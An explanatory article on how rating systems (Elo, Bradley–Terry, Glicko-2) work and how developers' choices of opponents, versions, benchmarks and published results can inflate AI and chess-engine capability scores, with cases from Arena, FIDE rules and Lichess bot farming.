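# How developers' choice of opponents, tests and evaluators can inflate AI capability claims

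## What a capability score measures and which parts a developer can choose

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI system did on a test. It may be the share of questions the system answered correctly, the share of games it won, or a rating computed from comparisons with other systems. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and customers, journalists and researchers use them to compare systems. The score depends on the system and on the test conditions, some of which the developer may set. For example, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that a chess-playing neural network built at Google DeepMind reached a rating of 2299 against other computer programs (bots) and 2895 against people on the online chess server Lichess.

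### Elo ratings

Both numbers are Elo ratings. An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from game results, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the two players will score against each other. Arpad Elo devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Online chess servers now use variants of it.

Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and let d be the player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score is then

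E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76, and a 400-point lead to 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

After the game, the server compares the actual score S with E and changes the player's rating by K(S − E). The constant K limits how far one game can move a rating. The Internet Chess Club's *Ratings* page gives K = 32 for games between players who have each played at least 20 rated games. When a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700, d is −200 and E is 0.24 for the lower-rated player. If that player wins, their rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the opponent's falls by the same amount. A draw adds about 8 points and a loss subtracts about 8. If the player keeps scoring 24% against opponents rated 1700, the gains and losses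 cancel over time and the rating stays near 1500.

A player's rating settles at the level where the formula's predictions match the player's results against the opponents it faced. The choice of opponents has little effect on the rating if the formula predicts equally well against everyone, but changes it if the formula gives too much credit for beating some kinds of opponent and too little for beating others.

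The formula uses only the difference between players' ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating on a server would not change any prediction, so a rating of 2300 has meaning only relative to the other ratings in its rating pool, the set of competitors who play one another and so share a scale. The Internet Chess Club tells its members that its ratings resemble those of the American and world chess federations but are "totally separate" from them.

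### The Bradley–Terry model

Elo's method updates ratings one game at a time, which suits people, whose strength changes. A fixed version of an AI model does not improve with practice, so there is no reason to give its latest results more weight than its earlier ones. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the results together. In the form that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set out, each competitor i has a strength γᵢ, a positive number, and

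probability that i beats j = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Substituting 10^(R/400) for γ, where R is a rating, turns the formula into Elo's.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games and B beats C in 75% of theirs. Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. On the Elo scale, that puts A 191 points above B and B 191 above C. The model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of games, even if the two have never met. This is its advantage over a plain table of win rates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a table ignores how strong each competitor's opponents were. The paper, a critique of the AI leaderboard Arena, is by researchers at several universities, a research institute and Cohere, a company with its own models on that leaderboard.

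The prediction about A and C is only as good as the conditions behind it, and there are three that matter here.

The model gives each competitor a single strength, the same against every opponent. No set of strengths can fit rock-paper-scissors results, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Fang and colleagues point out that n competitors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability, and the model has to reproduce them all from n − 1 free numbers. For 100 competitors, that means 4,950 probabilities from 99 numbers. When real results do not fit the model, the fitted strengths are a compromise across the pairs in the data, so a different mix of opponents can produce different strengths.

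The comparisons must also form a connected network, in which a chain of games links any two competitors. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that if the competitors fall into two groups that never play each other, no amount of data can rank a member of one group against a member of the other. In practice, the problem arises when two groups have played only a few games against each other. The model still places all the competitors on one scale, but the estimated offset between the groups depends on those few games.

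Lastly, the results must be a representative sample, which Singh and colleagues call unbiased sampling. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes the choice of whom to compare doesn't depend on the competitors' strengths. Uneven matching need not distort scores much if the single-strength assumption holds, because the model accounts for each opponent's strength. Removing results after seeing them distorts scores even then, because the remaining results no longer reflect how often the competitor wins.

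Rankings can still be inaccurate in practice when some models have been compared more often than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on two sets of crowdsourced votes on AI models. Researchers gave the systems part of each set and checked the rankings against win rates in the remaining votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

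### How a vote on Arena becomes a score

Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where users compare AI models. It opened in April 2023 as a research project and is now a company. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses that the platform, not the user, picks the two models. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking.

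The leaderboard originally updated Elo ratings after each vote. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group then running it, switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave "significantly more stable ratings" according to its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announcement. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. The fitted strengths then estimate the ranking that would result if every pair appeared equally often.

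According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from one-to-one chats that it converts into battles. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena fits an extra term to correct for each bias. It lists a public model once the rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena shows a confidence interval beside each score, along with a "rank spread", the best and worst rank compatible with all the models' intervals.

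Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that its scores "remain unbiased" whatever sampling probabilities it sets, because of the reweighting. That fairly describes the weights' effect on pairs whose votes are in the data. But the weights cannot correct for a model whose result never reached the leaderboard, and the score still depends on who voted, what prompts they typed and which rival models were on the site.

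### What the developer may control

Depending on the test, a developer may be able to choose any of the following:

- Opponents. An operator of a chess bot can turn games down. Ruoss and colleagues obtained the 2895 rating by having their network refuse games with other bots.
- The version submitted. In April 2025 Arena stated that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison (2025) reproduced the statement. Arena then added the version of the model that Meta had released for download.
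- The results published. Arena allows developers to test several private variants, unreleased versions of a model that appear under anonymous labels, and sends the results to the developer alone.
- Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. A developer can run many and report some.
- Comparators: the rival systems or earlier versions that appear next to the developer's own result, and the settings at which they ran.
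- Evaluators, which may be human voters, another AI model acting as judge, or an outside testing organisation.

Few tests let the developer choose all of these. On Arena, the developer cannot choose opponents or voters. Once Arena begins testing a publicly available model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. The developer still decides which version to enter and, before release, which of several variants to take forward. On a chess server, by contrast, a player may have a good deal of say over whom to play but cannot keep the results of rated games out of the rating.

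### Overestimates and overbroad claims

A published score can be too high in two senses, and they call for different remedies.

A capability score can be higher than the system would get on average if someone repeated the same test, because every score from a limited number of games, votes or questions contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on Arena and received scores of 1052 and 1069. If a developer published only the higher score, the published result would include some of that luck.

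A developer, or someone quoting the developer, can also make an overbroad claim by describing a score that is correct for the test's conditions as if it held more widely. Even if the chess network repeatedly earned 2895 against people on Lichess, it would be wrong to quote that number as its strength against bots.

For scores on a common scale, such as percentages of correct answers, the two errors add up:

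reported score − true performance under the claimed conditions = (reported score − true performance under the tested conditions) + (true performance under the tested conditions − true performance under the claimed conditions)

Suppose a system scores 83% on a coding benchmark, would average 80% over many repeats with fresh questions of the same kind, and manages 70% on the wider range of programming work that the announcement describes. The announcement overstates performance by 13 points, of which three come from overestimating the benchmark average and ten from the overbroad claim. Adding more questions would tend to shrink the three-point error but not the ten-point one. To correct the larger error, someone has to test the wider range of work or the developer has to narrow the description. The error from an overbroad claim is harder to compute with ratings, because two pools need not share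 a zero point. Subtracting 2299 from 2895 therefore does not measure how much weaker the chess network is against bots.

One choice can produce both errors. Suppose a developer tries ten variants on Arena and releases the one with the highest score. Part of its lead over the other nine is probably luck and will fade with new votes. Another part may be real, because Arena's users do prefer its answers, and will persist. But the Arena score does not show whether that advantage carries over to tasks such as legal research or debugging. Singh and colleagues observe that the final candidates for a release often differ in which tasks they do well.

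Developers can do all of this without intending to mislead. Someone has to choose the opponents and the version, and often has good reasons for the choice. Ruoss and colleagues turned down games with bots because they wanted a rating better calibrated against people. They printed the ratings against humans and against bots in the same table and wrote that the claim of grandmaster-level play "currently holds only against human opponents". Arena describes testing many variations before a release as ordinary practice among AI companies. Singh and colleagues want strict limits on private testing but accept that there are valid reasons to offer it. Picking the best of ten noisy scores produces the same upward bias whatever the developer's motive.

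## How choosing opponents changes a rating

### When choice gains nothing

Let p be a player's true average score against an opponent over a very large number of games. Each game changes the rating by K(S − E), where E is the score that the ratings predict, and S averages out at p, so the expected change per game is

K(p − E)

If the model holds and both ratings are accurate, p equals E and the expected change is zero, whoever the opponent is. Suppose K = 10 and a player rated 1700 plays eleven games against someone rated 1300. The odds are ten to one, so the player should win ten games, gaining 0.9 points each time, and lose one, dropping 9.1 points, which leaves the rating where it began. Against someone rated 2100, the player should win once and lose ten times, and the total change is again zero. In *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, Bodwin and Zhang (2022) make this a fairness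 condition that every rating system must meet.

The argument assumes the player's own rating is accurate. Suppose a player of true strength 1700 has a rating of 1500. At K = 10, this player gains an average of 2.8 points per game against opponents rated 1600, but only 1.0 against opponents rated 2000. Bodwin and Zhang point out that the expected change is largest when the opponent is halfway between the player's current and true ratings. An overrated player likewise loses points fastest against such an opponent. Ratings fluctuate by chance, so a player who seeks close games when underrated and lopsided ones when overrated will have a higher average rating than one who plays anyone.

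Bodwin and Zhang prove that no simple rating system can remove this incentive entirely and still describe a game like chess, which has many skill levels. If each level beats the one below in 75% of games, a system that gives players no reason to prefer one opponent over another can have only three levels. A weaker guarantee, limited to reasonably well-matched opponents, is possible if the predicted score rises linearly with the rating difference.

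Choosing opponents in this way only changes how fast a rating returns to its proper level. Errors are larger and last longer when the opponents' ratings are wrong, when the formula predicts results incorrectly, or when the player can decide when to stop playing.

### Misrated opponents

Suppose every opponent a player meets has a rating 100 points too high. The player scores 0.5 on average against an equally strong opponent, but the formula predicts 0.36, so at K = 10 the player gains an average of 1.4 points from the first game. The gains shrink as the player's rating rises, and stop when it is also 100 points too high, because the rating difference then matches the true difference in strength. If only half of these equally strong opponents are overrated, the player's rating settles 50 points too high.

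Playing more games against overrated opponents does not correct an inflated rating. But those opponents lose the points that the player gains, so the player has to keep finding new overrated ones to keep that rating.

Ratings in real pools can be systematically wrong, which makes misrated opponents easy to find. In *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, the chess statistician Sonas (2020) imagined a player rated 1950, with K = 20, choosing between tournaments run under the rules of FIDE, the International Chess Federation. He looked up how players of that level had scored between 2017 and 2019. Against a field rated 1400 to 1699, FIDE's table predicted a score of 89.0%, but they scored 81.5%, so the player could expect to lose 15 points in ten games. Against a field rated 2000 to 2299, the table predicted 25.7% and they scored about 30%, so the player could expect to gain about 9 points. By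 choosing the stronger field, the player could expect to finish about 24 points higher without playing any better.

According to Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the cause was that many newcomers received first ratings that were too low and then took points from their opponents. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against players rated near 1400, although the table predicted 8%. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating. In March 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000, by about 400 points at the bottom of the list, and changed how it calculates first ratings. Sonas's simulation suggested that the increase would remove about two-thirds of the error, so the 24-point advantage applies to the rating pool before that change.

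### Capped rating differences

A rating body can also make the formula mispredict by altering it. FIDE's 400-point rule treats any rating difference above 400 points as exactly 400. FIDE's table gives the favourite a predicted score of 0.92 at that difference (the formula gives 0.91), so the prediction never goes higher. The limit was originally 350 points, and was intended to encourage grandmasters to enter open tournaments, where they meet much weaker players.

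Players rated 700 points above their opponents score more than the predicted 0.92. Among 1.54 million FIDE-rated games played between 2007 and 2010, 53 had a rating difference of exactly 700 points, and the stronger players scored 98.1% in them (Sonas, 2011, *The Elo rating system*). At K = 10, that is an average gain of 10 × (0.98 − 0.92), or 0.6 points a game. Gains from playing misrated opponents shrink as the player's rating rises, but these gains continue because the predicted score stays at 0.92 however high the rating goes. Playing more games therefore makes the error larger. Chess players use the term "farming" for raising a rating by repeatedly playing opponents against whom the system awards too many points. Both human players and operators of chess bots have done this.

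Under the cap, favourites gain points on average only if they score above the expected 92%. In Sonas's data, favourites scored 88.2% at a difference of exactly 400 points, and so lost points. In games with a difference of 412 points or more, players rated 2400 to 2799 averaged 92.1% in 2022 and 2023, down from over 95% in 2010 and 2011, so by then they gained almost nothing on average. A player who can choose opponents can beat that average by picking much weaker ones. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports Sonas's count of 199 games, played between January 2022 and April 2023, in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%, worth about 0.45 points a game at K = 10.

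FIDE has changed the rule several times. In 2022 it let a player benefit only once per tournament, to stop titled players collecting points in weak events. In March 2024 it dropped that restriction, on Sonas's advice, because most heavy favourites were scoring less than 92%. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, won all 11 of his games at two American state championships in September 2025 against players rated no higher than 2250. Each win added 0.8 points to his rating, about nine in all. He played to complete the 40 games he needed to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, not to raise his rating.

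From 1 October 2025, FIDE used the full rating difference between opponents when calculating the ratings of players at 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. It said the change would make their ratings reflect performance "against a pool of statistically equal opponents". Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said "No more farming". According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), he also said that at least five other players at that level had regularly entered events with strings of very low-rated opponents.

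The amendment removes the reward but introduces the opposite error. Sonas considered a grandmaster who plays 13 games against opponents rated below 2000 and scores a typical 12.5. Under the old rule, the table predicted 12, and the grandmaster gained 5 points. Without the cap, it predicts very nearly 13, and the grandmaster loses 5. Two players on either side of the 2650 line can therefore make the same score, with one gaining points and the other losing them. Sonas thought that a cap at 500 or 600 points, with a predicted score of 96% or 98%, would probably have fitted the results better. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) notes that Nakamura soon lost 3.4 rating points under the amended rule despite winning an event in Canada with 5.5 out of 6. The grandmaster David Howell objected that FIDE's cut-off was arbitrary and would hurt players who earn their living at open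 tournaments.

FIDE had already chosen a cruder remedy for rapid and blitz chess. Its *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) leaves a game unrated if the players' ratings differ by 600 points or more and either player is rated above 2600.

### Matchups that one number cannot describe

Even with accurate opponents and no cap, a single rating fails when results run in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of their games. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings. If A plays only B, A's rating rises until the formula predicts a score of 0.7, which happens at a lead of

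400 × log₁₀(0.7 / 0.3) = 147 points

If A plays only C, A's rating settles 147 points below C's. Extra games only make these numbers more certain. A does beat B that often, so the 147-point lead correctly describes that matchup, but it is an error to quote it as A's strength in general.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined a real circle among programs that play the board game Go. They fitted Elo ratings to results from seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which judges positions, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves.

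| Matchup | Actual score of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction of the extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo names the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. The extended version, which Balduzzi and colleagues call multidimensional Elo, gives each player i two further numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, besides the rating rᵢ. With ratings in units of natural log-odds, it predicts

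log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

The last two terms can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once, but including them means that a single number per player is no longer enough to compare every pair.

Circular results also occur in human chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds a "spinning top" shape, in which they are most common at middling strength and rarer near the top. Elo can also mispredict results when there are no circles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to have a consistent order of strength, but that the differences do not add up as Elo requires. In the earlier example of two 75% win rates, Elo predicts that A will beat C in 90% of games. If the true figure is 80%, A would lose an average of one point per game against C at K = 10, and would keep a higher rating by playing only B.

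### Ratings that ignore duplicate opponents

The mix of opponents can change without anyone refusing a game. Suppose an exact copy of C joins the circle of A, B and C, and everyone plays everyone equally often. B now has two opponents it usually beats, while A has two it usually loses to. B's fitted rating is 35 points above C's and A's is 35 points below, a gap of 70 points between two players who were level before. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate a program's Elo rating by adding copies of a program it beats.

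Their remedy, Nash averaging, weights the opponents using an imaginary game. Two players each pick a mix of competitors, and each player's payoff is the average log-odds that its mix beats the other. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. It then scores every competitor by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix. In the circle, A, B and C each get a third of the weight. When the copy of C is added, the two Cs share C's third and every score stays at zero.

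The method can be applied to tasks as well as opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues used it on 20 competitors and 54 Atari video games, the human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the set of games was skewed towards those that programs play well.

Nash averaging has drawbacks. If one competitor beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and everyone's score then depends only on results against it. A small change in the results can also change the weights sharply. More important for opponent selection, the method removes the effect of surplus opponents but cannot make up for missing ones. If C is left out of the data, A simply looks better than B.

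Later work extends the idea to leaderboards such as Arena, where users vote and can submit many similar prompts. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, treat each comparison as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the prompt. They look for an equilibrium in which no player would gain by committing to a different choice, and rate each choice by how much a player would lose by switching to it. Adding copies of a model or prompt shifts Elo ratings but leaves these ratings unchanged.

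In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated how Elo and equilibrium ratings might affect AI development. In each round they added a new model, chosen to get the highest rating. Successive models specialised in whichever skill the prompts over-represented when Elo was used, but kept a broader range of skills under equilibrium ratings. The skills and prompts were invented, so the simulation illustrates the incentive but does not measure its effect on real developers.

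### Stopping at a peak

A player can also gain from chance alone, by choosing when to stop. An Elo rating never comes to rest, because every game moves it. To see how far it wanders, let x be the current rating minus the accurate one, and suppose that the opponents have accurate ratings and that there are no draws. Two forces act on x. When the rating is too high, the formula predicts too high a score and so pulls the rating back. For each point of error, the prediction is off by about

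b = (ln 10 / 400) × p(1 − p)

Luck pushes the rating up or down, and the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). After one game,

new x = (1 − Kb)x + K × luck

Once the rating has settled, its variance V is the same before and after a game, so V = (1 − Kb)²V + K²p(1 − p). For small K this gives

V ≈ Kp(1 − p) / 2b = 200K / ln 10 ≈ 87K

The typical spread is the square root of 87K, which is 29 points at K = 10 and 53 at K = 32. The term p(1 − p) cancels out, so the strength of the opponents hardly matters. Draws make results less variable, which reduces the spread. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove a similar result for a pool in which every rating changes at once, where the average error for small K is at most proportional to the square root of K.

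At K = 10, a settled rating is at least 29 points too high roughly a sixth of the time and at least 59 points too high about 2% of the time. Against evenly matched opponents, an error takes about 70 games to shrink to a third of its size. Even if every game is fair, a player who watches the rating for several hundred games and stops at its peak can keep a rating well above the accurate one.

Playing on after the peak would correct the error, because the formula then predicts too high a score and the rating tends to fall. But if the player still stops at a peak, playing more games beforehand makes the error worse, since there are more peaks to choose from. More games also don't narrow the spread, which depends on K. Averaging the rating over a long period would help, as would a Bradley–Terry fit, which has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 games against evenly matched opponents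 of known strength.

### Closed groups

In a basic Elo pool, the winner gains the points the loser loses, so the total number of points stays constant, as Cortez and Tossounian note. The total also stays constant within any group whose members play only each other, so a group that starts 100 points too high on average will still be 100 points too high after a million games.

Ratings within such a group can also drift. Suppose ten players all have ratings of 1500 and play only each other. One of them loses 200 points to the others and then quits. The remaining nine now average 1522, though none of them has improved. Anyone who joins the group meets overrated opponents, and a member who avoids outsiders keeps the inflated rating. Only games against the rest of the pool can correct the ratings. On a chess server, people and bots may form two such groups.

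FIDE's ratings show a milder form of this. Sonas argues that underrated newcomers pulled ratings down throughout the pool, and that this decline reached the strongest grandmasters last because they mostly play each other. Every January from 2010 to 2024, FIDE's list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. The 2200-and-above group began to shrink in the last five of those years, and by the time Sonas wrote, the number of players above 2600 was falling too. During such a lag, the strongest grandmasters' ratings are too high relative to those of weaker players, even if nobody has tried to protect them.

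### Uncertain ratings

Elo's formula treats a rating from ten games as if it were as reliable as one from a thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this Elo's fundamental weakness. Glicko-2 adds two numbers for each player. The rating deviation measures how uncertain the rating is. The player's true strength should lie within two deviations of the rating about 95% of the time. The volatility measures how erratic the player's results are. A new player starts with a rating of 1500, a deviation of 350 and a volatility of 0.06, according to *Decoding machine learning benchmarks* (2020).

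A single result moves a player's rating further when the deviation is larger. Suppose a newcomer rated 1500 beats an established player with the same rating and a deviation of 50. Under Glickman's formulas, the newcomer gains about 175 points and the loser drops about 5. If the winner were also an established player with a deviation of 50, the gain would be about 7. The newcomer now has a rating of 1675 and a deviation of about 248, so the 95% range runs from roughly 1180 to 2170.

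It makes sense for a rating to move quickly when little is known about the player, but this makes early ratings easy to misuse. A newcomer whose true strength is 1500 has an even chance of being rated 1675 after one such game, and could then stop playing. More games correct this error. Thirty games against similar opponents in one rating period would cut the deviation to about 63 points, and later results would then move the rating much less. If the rating is quoted without the deviation, readers can't tell whether it is based on one game or thirty.

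Players can also use the volatility number to inflate their ratings, as Bodwin and Zhang describe in the mobile game *Pokémon Go*. Players first lost on purpose until the game matched them only with much weaker opponents, whom they could beat or lose to at will. They then alternated wins and losses, which raised their volatility while their ratings stayed roughly level. Finally they played to win, and the high volatility made their ratings rise far above where they had started. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) proposes Elo-MMR, a rating system that still changes erratic players' ratings faster, and proves that it never rewards a player for losing on purpose.

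## What chess servers allow and forbid

A player can use these methods only with some control over whom to play, how often, or when to stop, and chess servers differ in how much control they allow. This matters most for computers, because an operator can set the conditions once and leave a program to play more than a hundred games in a morning.

### How players arrange games

Servers offer some or all of the following tools.

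| Tool | How it works | What a computer's operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open seek | A player advertises a game, and someone who sees the advertisement answers | The time control, the rating range and when to advertise |
| Direct challenge | One player names another, who accepts or declines | The exact opponent, if the opponent agrees |
| Filter formula | The server rejects requests that fail a stored condition, such as a maximum rating | The kind of opponent |
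| Refusal list | The server rejects requests from named accounts | Which individuals to avoid |
| Server pairing | Players join a queue and the server matches them | When to join and leave the queue |

Operators have legitimate reasons to decline games. In *How to deal with "abusers" on ICC?*, mathmoi reports that their chess program lost 300 rating points on the Internet Chess Club (ICC) because a stronger computer played it about 120 times and won every game. With K = 32, those figures fit two programs that began about 50 points apart and finished about 650 apart. The weaker program would have lost nearly half of the 300 points in the first 20 games.

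Other programmers suggested putting the opponent on the refusal list, or allowing no opponent more than two games in a row. mathmoi also considered a formula to block anyone rated more than 200 points higher, but didn't want to turn away stronger programs that would play only a few games. An operator who wanted to avoid strong opponents could use the same formula, and nobody could tell from the rating which motive the operator had.

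### The Internet Chess Club

The Internet Chess Club (ICC) forbids manipulating ratings. Its *ABUSE* page defines abuse as any action that gives someone a rating that is not "honest", whether too high or too low. Examples include losing on purpose, accepting repeated wins from someone who does, and playing rated games against one's own second account.

Another example is repeatedly playing the same line against a computer to gain points. A program that always answers the same moves the same way will keep losing to anyone who has found one winning sequence. ICC warns that it will change such a player's rating to whatever it considers reasonable. Administrators can also bar an account from rated games or close it. Seeking out weak opponents is not among the examples, but the definition is broad enough to cover it, and the administrators decide whether it does.

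Under the Internet Chess Club's *Computers On ICC* rules, anyone using a chess program must tell an administrator, who puts a (C) beside the account's name. A person and a program may not share an account. Computers may post seeks (open offers to play), accept challenges and ask for rematches, but should not send unsolicited challenges, because these annoy people who don't want to play computers.

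ICC lets these accounts filter opponents by rating. It gives the example of a computer whose formula blocks everyone rated below 2400. ICC asks the operator only to set a similar minimum rating for the computer's seeks, so that lower-rated members don't answer them and get rejected. Administrators may make the computer's games unrated until the operator complies. This requirement saves other members' time but doesn't make the computer's rating more accurate.

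The Internet Chess Club (ICC) also set up a pool in which the server paired computers automatically, and published monthly standings from August 2015 to December 2016. Operators typed a command to join and waited for an opponent. ICC changed the time control from month to month, awarded prizes and then reset the pool.

A player who disconnected lost the game, except in rare cases when both players had severe connection problems. ICC accepted that this rule would lower the ratings of players with unreliable connections, but thought it worthwhile because it removed "a whole set of possible abuses and disputes". Without it, an operator might have escaped a loss by cutting the connection. Operators could still leave the queue before the server paired them, which gave them some influence over whom they played when few computers were waiting.

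### The Free Internet Chess Server

The Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) places tighter limits on the program than on its opponents. According to its *computers* help file, last modified in 2008, operators must apply for a computer account. They must apply again before changing the engine (the program that chooses the moves), significantly altering its strength, or playing time controls or variants that FICS has not approved. The account's public notes must name its owner, the engine and the type of machine.

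These rules tie each rating to one program. If an operator swapped engines every few weeks, the account's rating would mix their results, and a reader could not tell how strong any one engine was. ICC requires less. Holders of its free computer accounts must state the program's name and version and the machine it runs on, but the rules do not forbid changing the program.

FICS also forbids rated games between a computer account and its operator, or between two accounts with the same owner, except in the server's automated tournaments. Otherwise, an operator with two accounts could move rating points from one to the other. But the rule does not stop anyone from repeatedly playing a weak program that belongs to somebody else. One programmer who replied to mathmoi called this practice very common, especially on FICS.

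### Two ratings on Playchess

In November 2017, Playchess, a server run by the German chess software company ChessBase, began keeping separate ratings for games with chosen and unchosen opponents. ChessBase's *New ratings on Playchess* (2017) describes being able to handpick opponents as a flaw of the old system. Playchess kept the old ratings under the name "Classic" and added "Pool" ratings for players who let the server match them with an opponent rated as close to them as possible. ChessBase called the Pool ratings "more realistic and somewhat fairer", but published no data comparing the two.

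Pool and Classic ratings were not fully separate. The server could pair someone seeking a Pool game with someone seeking a Classic game, and the result changed the first player's Pool rating and the second player's Classic rating. The Classic player's filter formula still applied, so Pool players, who could not choose their opponents, sometimes faced opponents who had in effect chosen them. Pool ratings also started from players' existing Classic ratings, so any error in a Classic rating carried over until new results corrected it.

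Some users objected. One, who often played at night when few others were waiting, complained of being paired with much weaker opponents, which meant gaining few points for a win and losing many for a defeat. A server can pair players of similar strength only when enough of them are waiting. The system was not necessarily unfair, though, because those gains and losses cancel out on average if both ratings are accurate. Another user said that choosing opponents had made Playchess different from other sites.

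### Bots on Lichess

Lichess gives programs separate accounts, marked with a BOT tag. When Lichess introduced these accounts, it let them send and accept challenges but barred them from open seeks, server pairing, tournaments and leaderboards. Every bot game therefore began with a direct challenge, the method that gives the operator the most control over who the program plays.

Some of this has changed, since a group of Lichess users now runs regular tournaments for bots, but bots must still use marked accounts. Under Lichess's fair-play rules as of August 2026, a program may play moves only through the official interfaces for bots and for electronic boards.

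Lichess let bots play rated games so that their opponents would try hard. It had once rated its built-in computer levels, but people did not play them seriously when they had no points to lose. People therefore gained or lost points in rated games against bots, at half the usual rate. Lichess expected bots to remain a minority, and wrote that they would not visibly change the site's rating distribution as long as they made up less than 0.1% of new accounts. Even if their small numbers protect people's ratings, a bot's own rating can still be inaccurate.

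The announcement also addressed people who might create a bot to farm points from it. Lichess called this "sandbagging or boosting", meaning deliberately manipulating a rating, and wrote that it detects and bans offenders. The announcement did not discuss operators who repeatedly challenge other people's weaker bots.

Lichess declined to rank bots, arguing that the winner would be whoever ran Stockfish, a very strong free chess engine, on the most powerful computer. Competition would make sense only if Lichess ran all the engines itself, which it did not plan to do.

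### The unofficial bot leaderboard

A team of Lichess users set up its own ranking of bots. The rules on its page, *Leaderboard of BOTs*, exclude a bot for farming weaker opponents for rating points, for playing only against people, or for playing too often against other bots with the same owner. If an operator farms with one account, all their other accounts are removed from the leaderboard too. The rule against playing only people would exclude the Google DeepMind network, because Ruoss and colleagues obtained its 2895 rating by refusing games with bots.

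To appear on the list, a bot must also have played at least 50 rated games of the relevant type, including one in the past week. Its rating deviation, the Glicko-2 measure of uncertainty, must be below 75 in standard chess. This requirement slows farming, because a win against a much weaker opponent is weak evidence of the winner's strength. Under Glickman's formulas, ignoring volatility, a new account with a deviation of 350 needs about 21 games against established, equally rated opponents to get below 75. If the opponents are always 600 points weaker, it needs about 170 games, which an operator can still complete by leaving the bot running.

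In December 2023 the leaderboard's maintainer, Ibai Burgos Sánchez, accused an operator of farming. The operator, Eduard, in *Is Lichess Elo system OK?*, had complained about being put on the list of banned bots. Burgos Sánchez replied with figures for two of Eduard's bots in bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game:

- One had played 73 games and won 71. By his count, 67 of those wins came against three bots rated roughly 550 to 650 points lower.
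- The other had won 187 of 213 games, with 166 of the wins against bots rated mostly 500 to 600 points lower.

Burgos Sánchez alleged that Eduard had "artificially increased" the ratings by playing very weak bots while the accounts' rating deviations were still high. Eduard answered that Lichess did not forbid any of this, and that the leaderboard's rule did not limit the number of such games or the rating gap. The leaderboard's maintainer therefore decided cases at his own discretion. Eduard had never asked to be on the list and had not known its rules. A script added every bot it found online, whether or not the owner wanted a ranking. Burgos Sánchez agreed that Eduard had broken only the team's rules, not Lichess's.

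The figures show whom the first bot played, but games this one-sided are poor evidence of whether its rating was too high. At a gap of 600 points, the Elo formula predicts a score of 97%. The bot scored between 97% and 100% against the three weak opponents, depending on whom it played in the two games it failed to win. An accurately rated bot would do about as well, but so might one overrated by 100 points, whose expected score is about 65 out of 69.

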